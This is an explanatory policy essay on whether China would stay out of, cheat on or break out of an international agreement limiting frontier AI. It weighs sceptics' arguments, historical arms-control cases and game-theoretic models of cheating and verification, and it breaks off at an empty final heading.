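# Would China Defect from an International AI Agreement?

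## What does the argument claim, and what counts as defection?

An international AI agreement is a commitment between governments about how they will build, use or oversee artificial intelligence. Researchers, campaigners and several heads of AI companies want governments to slow or limit the development of the most powerful systems, because they fear that such systems could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Many Americans who oppose the idea answer that China would either refuse to sign or sign and cheat, so the United States would restrain only itself.

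The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one takes a vast amount of processing power, or compute, from specialised chips, and companies need more compute to run the model for customers. Governments can limit foreign access to compute through export controls, which restrict sales of chips, chipmaking tools and other technology abroad. The United States uses them to limit what Chinese firms can buy. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, former White House official Chris McGuire estimates that China produces about 2 percent as much AI computing power each year as American firms do, though Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle American chips.

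The United States and China matter most because they have the two strongest AI industries, and a limit that excluded either would leave a leading developer free to continue. The American lead, meaning how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, is short. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts it at about seven months, and McGuire says eight.

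### The four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. An agreement would restrain the United States. American companies would build weaker systems than they otherwise could, or build them later.
2. China would not do its part. It would stay out, cheat in secret, or leave and race ahead.
3. The United States would not find out in time to respond.
4. The resulting loss would be worse for the United States than having no agreement.

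Restraint therefore defeats its own purpose: a country that limits itself for the sake of safety ends up less safe.

McGuire states premises 2 and 3 together, writing that China is extremely unlikely to accept meaningful constraints and that, if it did, nobody could verify the agreement and China would probably not abide by it. Premise 4 comes from an older, general American scepticism about arms control. In a study of how Washington practises arms control, Dodge (2026) blames persistent myths for agreements that opponents could exploit and that damaged American security. One of those myths is that negotiating over weapons improves relations between rivals. Dodge finds something closer to the reverse, that hostility frustrates negotiations and they progress once it has eased.

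Premise 1 needs checking because many proposed agreements would require much less than a limit. The premise may seem obvious for an actual limit, since a limit is meant to restrain both sides.

The conclusion depends on every step. For instance, if the United States could detect a breach within weeks, American companies could go back to full speed having lost little, no matter how badly China had cheated.

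The same reasoning applies to both countries. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a Chinese government that held back its own developers while believing that American ones were secretly pressing on would also have strong reason to defect. On this view, restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. That makes verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, central to whether an agreement would hold. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and accepts a lower standard, under which cheating is detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that each side is better off keeping the agreement.

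### Three ways to defect

Defection here means failing to do one's part in an agreement. China could do that by staying out, cheating in secret or withdrawing.

Staying out, or non-participation, means refusing to join or joining only a version that demands nothing. For example, Washington might propose a cap on the compute that any company may use to train a model, and Beijing might decline or offer instead to sign a declaration that AI should be safe. There are already signs of this. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a worldwide "pacing of the frontier". Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also expect Beijing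 to reject any deal that would keep China permanently in second place. But they want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal, so they treat a Chinese refusal as something that bargaining could change.

Covert cheating means remaining a party to an agreement while secretly breaking it. For example, China could sign the cap, let inspectors into its known data centres, and train a bigger model in an undeclared building. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls chips outside any monitoring "dark compute" and recommends that governments start now on keeping the quantity small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a technical report written around a hypothetical deal between the US and China, deals mainly with this kind of breach. It assumes that the cheating state spends billions of dollars on AI and perhaps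 billions more on defeating the checks.

Breakout means openly leaving or breaking an agreement and moving fast before the other side can respond. China might observe the cap for three years, fill new data centres with chips for permitted work such as serving customers, then announce its departure and switch them all to training. AI Futures Project warns that under a long agreement, chips that nobody may use for advancing AI would pile up like "dry tinder", and that progress after a collapse could be very fast. In an earlier plan, the group even proposed "mutually assured compute destruction".

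A breakout can be legal. Treaties commonly let a member withdraw after giving notice, and some ask it to disclose the extraordinary events that led it to leave. Finke finds such a clause in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and notes that members may still dispute whether an exit was legitimate, as they have over North Korea's withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The period is short so that members can stay ahead of an outsider who starts building. But the same clause would give Washington only four months' formal warning if China withdrew.

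These possibilities call for different evidence. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty in force binds "the parties to it", who must perform it in good faith, so a state that refuses to sign has not broken a commitment. Judging whether China would join requires looking at its interests, its public positions and the terms on offer. Judging whether it would cheat requires looking at its record under agreements it has joined and the odds of getting caught. Breakout depends more on what China could build in the months after leaving, and on what might push it to leave.

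Writers often conflate refusing an agreement with breaking one. McGuire cites both China's long refusal to agree to substantive arms control with the United States and its poor record of keeping the commitments it does make. Only the record bears directly on cheating. The refusals could even be evidence against it, since a government that planned to sign and then ignore its promises would have less reason to refuse.

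Non-participation also fits the argument badly, because Washington would know about it on the first day. The claim that the United States would not find out in time therefore doesn't apply. The United States would lose something only if it restrained itself anyway.

### What an agreement might demand

How much defection would hurt depends on what the agreement asks for, and proposals range from regular meetings to caps on the technology itself.

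A dialogue commits governments only to talk. The United States and China held one on AI in 2024. According to McGuire, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. If China was acting in bad faith, the United States lost little besides time.

Incident warnings require more of each government, which must tell the other when an AI system does something dangerous, such as attacking computers without being told to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praises White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. If one government hid an incident, the other would know about as little as it did before the hotline existed, or be somewhat worse off if it had come to assume that silence meant nothing had gone wrong.

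A use limit restricts what an AI system may be used for. In 2024 the US and China agreed that a human would always make any decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met President Xi in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said the two had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Breaking such a rule could bring a real military advantage, but only in particular operations, and the rule leaves both countries free to build the strongest models they can. McGuire doubts that use limits will spread far, because he sees no military capability other than nuclear weapons for which both governments would willingly give up the benefits of AI.

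A capability limit restricts how powerful an AI system a country may develop. Finke examines a ceiling on the compute used to train a model, which negotiators could raise in stages as the risks came down. Even a low ceiling would not stop progress altogether, because developers would keep finding better data and algorithms. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) goes further: a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training, to prevent the premature development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

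Other designs don't limit the size of the model. AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on published safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Or they might have to do their AI research only with models at least nine months old. The group wrote these rules for American companies but recommends broadly similar ones for an international deal.

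The argument applies most strongly to capability limits. Talks and hotlines barely restrain anyone, so for them premise 1 is false and there is little to lose. A capability limit asks the leading country to hold back the technology that gives it its lead. It also gives a cheat much more to gain, because a stronger model is useful for nearly everything. McGuire expects a narrower gap to let China threaten the United States with Chinese AI and to send more of the economic gains to Chinese companies. The advantage might also grow by itself. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If so, a few months of secret work would bring a larger advantage than they did a year or two ago. And with a lead of only seven or eight months, it would be hard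 to catch a cheat "in time".

American policy already treats the categories differently. In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) lists competition with China among the main reasons. Two months later the president said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". The two positions are consistent if the guardrails do not restrict development.

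### One-sided and mutual restraint

In a unilateral pause, a country stops regardless of what others do. In a mutual, conditional pause, each country stops only if the other does, and may restart if the other restarts. Opponents of a pause often attack the unilateral kind when supporters have proposed the mutual kind. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a dialogue by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, satirizes this pattern. Its Supporter proposes negotiating a transparent and enforceable pause with China, and its Opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause unilaterally.

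Alexander backs the Supporter with quotations. The campaign group PauseAI asks for an international pause under a treaty that China must also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the goal is not for one's own country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at a recent round of protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then everyone else. The Supporter would gladly debate two other worries, that China might refuse a deal (non-participation) or might accept one and secretly defect (covert cheating). Alexander does not name breakout, though it is a danger for the kind of pause the Supporter wants.

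Alexander's claim that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause" is a little too strong. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop AI data-centre projects in the United States until the country has strong safeguards. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without safeguards of their own, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). That would reduce China's supply of American chips, but the American moratorium would apply whether or not China adopted one. According to a headline in Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal for AI data*, Senator John Fetterman called the proposal "China First". The bill is a real example of the one-sided restraint that critics complain about.

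Opponents make the same complaint about much milder domestic rules. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned in June 2026 that the United States could lose a lead of six to nine months through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). This argument doesn't require showing that China would cheat, because China promises nothing under US domestic rules.

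AI Futures Project would prefer a deal with China but is willing to see the United States slow down first. This is partly because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so an American slowdown would slow China too. The group puts the American lead in raw capability at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. The United States could also speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The group thinks a unilateral slowdown would gain a year or so at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades.

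Amodei also starts domestically, with Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators employee-like access whether or not its competitors do. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate next, followed by an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, with compliance checks. Amodei does not want a halt at any stage, and in the November essay calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. The United States would keep its export controls while seeking China's cooperation.

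A conditional agreement changes what the argument has to prove, because American restraint would end once Washington discovered a serious breach. The damage would then depend on how long China could cheat unnoticed, how much it could build in that time, and how quickly American companies could resume development at full speed.

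## Who makes the argument, and what reasons do they give?

Three papers from American policy experts, all published in 2026, make the case at length. They all oppose signing an agreement with China now to limit AI development. They disagree about whether Washington should talk to Beijing at all and whether China might someday keep a deal.

### Three versions of the argument

The harshest version of the argument is in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), by Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that Beijing would welcome AI arms control for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat. The United States enforces treaties at home as a matter of law, so American companies would mostly obey the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure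 that Chinese companies did not. Second, China is behind in both AI models and the hardware to run them, and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up.

The point about law is plausible. An American company that broke the rules would have to worry about prosecutors, whistleblowers and the press, and a Chinese company acting on the Party's orders would worry about them much less. Dodge and Hochberg add that China already behaves this way in trade, taking the benefits of agreements and using state power to stop its partners from enforcing its obligations. But this only shows that Beijing could cheat more easily than Washington. They cite no Chinese document, official or defector to show that Beijing intends to cheat, and instead infer it from the kind of government China has.

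Whether their second reason holds depends on the kind of limit. If an agreement set a fixed cap on training compute, China could catch up while the United States was held at the cap, so China would gain even if it kept every promise. If both countries slowed down in proportion, the United States would stay ahead, and China would gain only by cheating.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that past treaties kept Americans from learning about the weapons they covered, while a rival that ignored the rules learned more. And they distrust the institutions Beijing proposes. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, put forward a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they see as a way to spread technology to China and its allies and to delay the leading country with regulation. They compare it to Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American initiative to share civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up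 in weapons programmes. That history is a good reason to be careful about sharing technology, but it has little bearing on a mutual limit, which needn't involve sharing any.

Dodge and Hochberg instead want the United States to deny China chips, software and talent as broadly as possible, and to develop AI as fast as it can. They list leaks in the existing export controls to show how hard it would be to enforce an agreement. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. The same leaks also weaken Dodge and Hochberg's own plan. They answer that governments could enforce the controls much more rigorously, but a supporter of an agreement could say the same about inspections. According to a note in the paper,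 the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that contains these cases and the claim that verification is almost impossible. The two reasons about Beijing's motives appear outside that section.

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, takes a milder position. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, written in May 2026 in the week before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, welcomes talks but opposes signing any agreement. It argues that cheating on AI is easy and hard to detect, since inspectors have nothing comparable to a battleship's tonnage to measure, and that whichever side honours an agreement is therefore likely to end up constrained alone. It doesn't claim that Beijing plans to cheat.

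R Street fears that officials will begin by exchanging views, then want something to show for it, and finally sign commitments that bind their own companies. It was especially worried that the Treasury Department, which was to lead the American side, would negotiate the kind of formal framework that looks good at a summit. It would prefer crisis channels, voluntary norms and some consensus about AI in military systems, and its model is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The example is awkward for R Street because the hotline was itself a signed agreement and, as McGuire points out, the two governments signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in the same year, 1963.

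McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia and later headed US-China AI policy at the National Security Council. He thinks China would not comply under current conditions, more because of its position than its character. Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind than about a terrorist with a dangerous model, so they use safety talks to ask for technology. Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and some of them think Soviet concessions helped bring down the Soviet Union. China has also never experienced anything like the Cuban missile crisis. McGuire says American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing before that crisis and reached their first agreements within nine months of it.

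McGuire wants to change China's position by widening the American lead through tighter export controls. If China saw the gap growing and felt threatened by American AI, it might value even modest limits on the United States enough to accept limits on itself. It would also be much more likely to keep to those limits, because it would expect superior American models to help catch and punish any breach. Two other ways to change Beijing's mind are to let China catch up and to wait for a disaster, but McGuire rejects both as gambles.

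This doesn't fit well with McGuire's statement that any agreement would be impossible to verify. If China could one day fear detection, verification is a matter of degree, and improving it might help as much as widening the lead. Waiting for the American lead to grow is also a problem, because the larger it is, the less reason Washington would have to give any of it up. Salib would instead threaten China's trade now.

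Dodge and Hochberg leave no such opening. They put the chance that any treaty would actually limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

### The argument in politics

American officials usually give a much shorter version. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. In Metacast's transcript of the podcast, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, Vance replies that he doesn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" (PRC is the People's Republic of China).

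By 2026 the tone was firmer. A June episode of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In September, after Amodei and other company heads called for slower development, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He conceded that there could be guardrails, but the next day, 14 September, he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

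By then Vance had turned against the AI companies. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he called their push for regulation a "Trojan horse", but *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (IANS, 2026) adds that he did want rules that would address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China. On 15 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium, as quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

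Trump gave his fullest explanation on 26 September, just after hosting Xi in Washington. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

No one claims in these September statements that China would cheat. Trump objects to giving up a lead, and that objection would apply even if China kept its word. Johnson's claim is true of a moratorium that only the United States observes, but it is true of a mutual one only if China would defect or the terms would let it catch up. Trump's remarks are also evidence of the timing problem with McGuire's plan, since a president who thinks his country is far ahead sees little point in a deal.

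*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents during Xi's visit. This is close to R Street's recommendation of talks and a hotline without limits on development.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* says that Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked for a formal agreement on how the United States and China develop, test and use frontier models. The senators, all Democrats, also asked the president to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

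In the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China*, foreign affairs analyst Sean Durns makes the fuller political case against trusting Beijing. The "armistice" is a mutual agreement to stand down on AI. Durns says that China has lied about its nuclear arsenal, COVID-19, spy balloons and carbon emissions, and concludes that it would lie about AI too. Some of these were false public statements, and only some involve promises China had made, so they are better evidence about whether to believe what China says than about whether it keeps agreements. An agreement also needn't depend on believing China if it includes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, as Wagman proposes.

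Durns's other two points are harder to dismiss. Beginning about fifteen years ago, China broke up much of the American spy network on its territory, which left Washington less able to detect violations itself. Durns also argues that American politicians who had backed arms agreements with the Soviet Union became invested in them and were reluctant to admit that the agreements were failing. If that is right, detecting a violation is not enough, because someone in Washington must also be willing to announce it and act on it.

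### Three historical analogies

R Street, like Dodge and Hochberg, supports its predictions with cases from the twentieth century. Governments failed to notice a violation in some of these cases, and in others they knew what was happening and did little.

**Japan and the naval treaty.** In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. R Street says the treaty appeared to work for about a decade, until Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction while its former partners, which had planned their navies around the limits, stayed constrained.

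This was a breakout, and the other members could detect it without spies. The treaty had no inspectors, but members had to tell one another when they laid down a battleship and how large it would be, and battleships take years to build. Japan announced its exit in December 1934. The treaty required two years' notice, so its limits lapsed for every member at the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and France chose to accept new limits on the size of ships and guns in a 1936 treaty, which allowed them to build bigger if an outsider did. By 1938 they had used that clause. Japan concealed the true size of its giant Yamato-class battleships, but it laid down the first of them in 1937, when the old limits no longer applied.

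So the failure was mainly in the response. The treaty was only part of the cause, since for years Congress didn't fund all the ships that the naval treaties allowed. R Street is right that a country can't rebuild a fleet quickly after years of planning around a limit. For AI, this is a reason to keep the chips, power and staff that a country would need to resume development, and to set a notice period long enough to use them.

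R Street's second case, the Soviet biological weapons programme, fits the argument better. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned biological and toxin weapons, and then secretly built one of the largest such programmes in history. The convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

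R Street's claim that the countries that complied never saw the defection coming is right about the scale of the programme but understates what they suspected. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government publicly raised the possibility of a violation the following year. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the US had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that it had existed.

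Detection failed first, and then suspicions went unresolved for about a decade because the convention gave no one the power to settle them. This is a strong argument against an AI agreement without inspections. Its strength against an agreement with inspections depends on whether a large training run is as easy to hide as a laboratory.

The case is weaker as evidence that restraint puts the honest party at a disadvantage. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, because he saw little military use for them. The United States would probably have done without them whether or not Moscow signed the convention. A limit on AI would require it to hold back something it badly wants, so a Soviet-style deception could do it more harm.

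Dodge and Hochberg use the 1919 Treaty of Versailles to illustrate how a dictatorship exploits agreements that democracies obey. The treaty capped the German army at 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and an air force. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927 and reported violations. The German army trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, out of the inspectors' reach, but a British newspaper exposed its dealings with the Soviets in 1926. In 1935 Hitler announced an air force and conscription. Britain responded within months by signing an agreement that let Germany build a larger navy.

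Dodge and Hochberg say that the other powers knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the political will to enforce it. This is the clearest failure to respond of the three cases. It is also a poor example of the legal imbalance they describe, because the treaty's military limits applied to Germany, which broke them, and not to the victors. Britain and France were slow to rearm because of money and public opinion, and no court was holding them to the treaty.

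In two of these cases, the violation or exit was public, and the problem was what other governments did next. This supports Durns's doubt that Washington would act on what it knew. But responding to a violation would be easier under an AI agreement than it was under Versailles. To enforce Versailles, France and Britain had to threaten a war that few of their citizens wanted. If China broke a conditional AI agreement, the United States could respond by letting its own companies resume work, which many of them would be eager to do.

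### Does China want an agreement or not?

Dodge and Hochberg say China wants AI arms control so it can cheat, while McGuire says China is extremely unlikely to accept it. Either claim is a reason for Washington not to sign, but they can't easily both be true of the same kind of agreement.

Events in September 2026 provided a rough test of these accounts. The heads of leading American AI companies were asking for a slowdown coordinated with China, and if Beijing had meant to sign and cheat, it would have had good reason to encourage them. Instead, on the day Trump posted about guardrails, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. Chinese experts told Qi that the proposals were a way to contain China. These responses fit McGuire's account better. The test is only rough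 because Amodei wanted to keep American export controls, and a government might refuse that offer but accept a fairer one. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, noted that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position, so Beijing was not opposed to every kind of rule.

Distinguishing dialogues and institutions from capability limits resolves much of the conflict. McGuire writes that Beijing has long sought a dialogue on AI safety but resists anything that would stop it from closing the gap. Dodge and Hochberg's main evidence of Chinese enthusiasm is Li Qiang's proposal. As they describe it, the proposal was about cooperation, shared technology and governance frameworks, not a cap on how powerful AI may become. China can consistently want dialogue and institutions while refusing capability limits, but in that case there is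 little evidence that it is trying to lure the United States into a strict limit.

Sceptics could reconcile the two claims in other ways. Beijing might be refusing publicly so that it can get better terms, and might still sign and cheat later. Or it might be refusing because it expects inspectors to catch it cheating. That would support the sceptics' view of China's motives but undercut their view of verification, since a government sure it could hide its breaches would have less to fear from inspections. Such a government might still object to letting foreigners into its data centres, where they could learn other secrets.

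In their conclusion, Dodge and Hochberg retreat to a broader claim, that China will take part only so far as its leaders expect a comparative advantage. China could either sign or refuse without contradicting this claim. They also don't specify what Beijing would count as a gain. If China's leaders care only about their position relative to the United States, no limit can attract both governments, because any improvement for one is a loss for the other. McGuire thinks at least one danger would hurt both countries: a terrorist using an AI model to build a biological weapon. A limit that made this less likely could leave both better off, provided each expected the other to comply.

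## When does cheating on an agreement pay?

A government may break an agreement because it hopes to gain by cheating, or because it fears that the other side will cheat first. These motives can look the same to outsiders, but reassurance helps only if the motive is fear. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains the difference with two simple games. Much of the dispute over an AI agreement is about which game the United States and China are playing.

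### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two partners in crime are held by the police, and each must choose whether to stay silent or betray the other in the hope of going free. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the thought experiment in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In an AI agreement, each country chooses between restraint and racing. In the table, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and the American result is listed first.

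| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China restrains itself (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained themselves.

The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing.

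| Stag hunt | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt, neither country wants to take advantage of the other. If the United States expects China to hold back, its best choice is to hold back too, but if it expects China to race, it should race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and fear alone can push the countries into racing, which is worse for both. Jervis explains that a hunter might worry that a companion doesn't understand the plan, can't resist chasing a rabbit, or distrusts someone else in the party. Voicing these doubts makes the other hunters more nervous. Governments have the further problem that leaders who sincerely want to keep an agreement can't bind their successors.

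The case against an agreement mostly assumes a prisoner's dilemma. R Street predicts that whichever side honours a deal will end up constrained alone, as the first table implies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "breakout" would be too easy, since a country that fell months behind might stay behind permanently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma as the usual objection to a ban on superintelligence, because both countries might be better off with a mutual ban but each would have an incentive to carry on. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the same problem formally. In the model, countries are likely to race when the benefits of coming first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still race,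 but cooperation becomes more stable.

Many critics think the risks are great enough to turn the race into a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that is a reason both to race and to fear the race, which could start a war between great powers or end with nobody in control of the AI.

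*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that quotes and disputes Aschenbrenner's argument, works out where one game becomes the other. Suppose that China has paused. If the United States pauses too, nothing changes, and the result is worth 0. If it races, it might win something worth W, but there is a probability d that it loses control of its AI and suffers a catastrophe that costs X. Racing is better only if

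(1 − d)W > dX, which means d < W/(W + X).

If a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as winning would be good, pausing is the better choice only when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if the catastrophe would be nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it would be 99 times as bad. Nobody knows the true values, and governments will act on their own estimates. A leader who dismisses the danger therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma even if the danger is real.

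Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result in a more detailed model, in which a country that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. In one case, two evenly matched countries are in a winner-takes-all contest where a modest lead usually decides the winner. By the model's formulas, a mutual pause becomes stable once losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Above about 8.9 times, each country should pause even if the other doesn't. Between those values, they are in a stag hunt.

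The same model can also produce an outcome much closer to what American sceptics fear. When one country is well ahead, it may pause for fear of catastrophe while the country behind races to overtake it. The follower will hold back only if it rates the danger much higher than the leader does. China is the follower, so American alarm about AI is not enough to make a deal stable.

Governments can also easily leave mutual restraint out of the comparison. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian-Afghan border. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would, and it concluded that Britain should build.

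### What changes when the players meet again

Players in a prisoner's dilemma can still cooperate if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose that the United States restrains itself for as long as China does, but races permanently after the first breach. If the numbers in the first table are treated as amounts, China gains 1 immediately by cheating (4 instead of 3) and then loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If China values each round at a fraction f of the one before, its future losses add up to f/(1 − f). These losses exceed the gain of 1 when f is above one half, so China loses overall by cheating if it cares about the next round more than half as much as this one.

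*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) calls the weight of these later rounds the "shadow of the future", and adds that players must be able to tell whether the other side has defected. Jervis suggests splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can check on the other at every step and loses little if the other cheats. For example, an AI agreement could start with declarations of data centres and add limits on training only after inspectors had checked them.

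However, repetition deters cheating only if there is a next round. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few months' lead could become permanent, there might be no next round after one successful breach, so a threat to stop cooperating would not deter it. Repetition helps more if leads tend to erode, or if the limit applies to systems still well short of providing a decisive advantage.

### The cheater's calculation

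The tables also leave out secrecy. A country that cheats covertly may never face a response, so it has to weigh the odds of getting caught.

Compare cheating with keeping the agreement, and let the value of keeping it be 0. If China cheats and nobody finds out in time, it gains G. If the United States catches it in time to respond, China loses L. The probability of that is p. On average, cheating brings China

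(1 − p)G − pL.

This is above zero, and cheating pays, when

p < G/(G + L).

For instance, let G be 10. If L is 5, cheating pays as long as the chance of detection is below 10/15, or 0.67. If L is 20, the threshold falls to 10/30, or 0.33. A heavier penalty can therefore make up for weaker inspections, and inspectors don't need to find every breach. (The evidence on whether the United States could catch China, and on what Beijing would gain or lose, comes later.)

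The penalty matters as much as the inspections. When L is close to zero, as it was for Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, the threshold is close to 1, so a country can profit from cheating even when it expects its rivals to notice.

This formula has the same form as the one that separates the two games, except that there the catastrophe takes the place of the penalty. The catastrophe can harm even a cheater that inspectors haven't caught. People who think AI is very dangerous therefore tend to worry less about cheating, because they expect a sensible government not to want what it could get by cheating.

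The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this kind of calculation to an AI pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma in which each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer at 3.2. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the rival catches it and restarts. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

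A detection rate just high enough to make cheating unprofitable doesn't make the honest side safe. If the follower cheated anyway at that rate, it would succeed about 68 percent of the time. A government that wanted protection against a reckless or mistaken rival would need much better monitoring than one that only wanted to deter a careful rival.

The inspectors' job also gets harder over time. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, however, so a secret project could move faster the later it began. Catching up would take 8.6 months after one year of the pause and only 5.7 after two, when inspectors would have to reach the same 32 percent in less than half the original time. With the monitoring costs that Gan assumes, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If monitoring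 cost half as much, it would stay worthwhile for about 32 months. These dates depend on assumed payoffs and costs, so they are not forecasts, but the problem would arise under any pause that let both sides keep accumulating compute.

The honest side also might not respond to cheating. In Gan's model, it restarts because an open race is better than waiting while the rival advances, but that might no longer be true if the race were dangerous enough. Jervis describes the result as a game of Chicken, in which mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides and each tries to convince the other that it won't back down. China might then cheat openly and bet that a frightened United States would stay paused. So greater danger makes cheating less attractive in itself, but it can also weaken the threat meant to deter it.

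### When is it worth signing?

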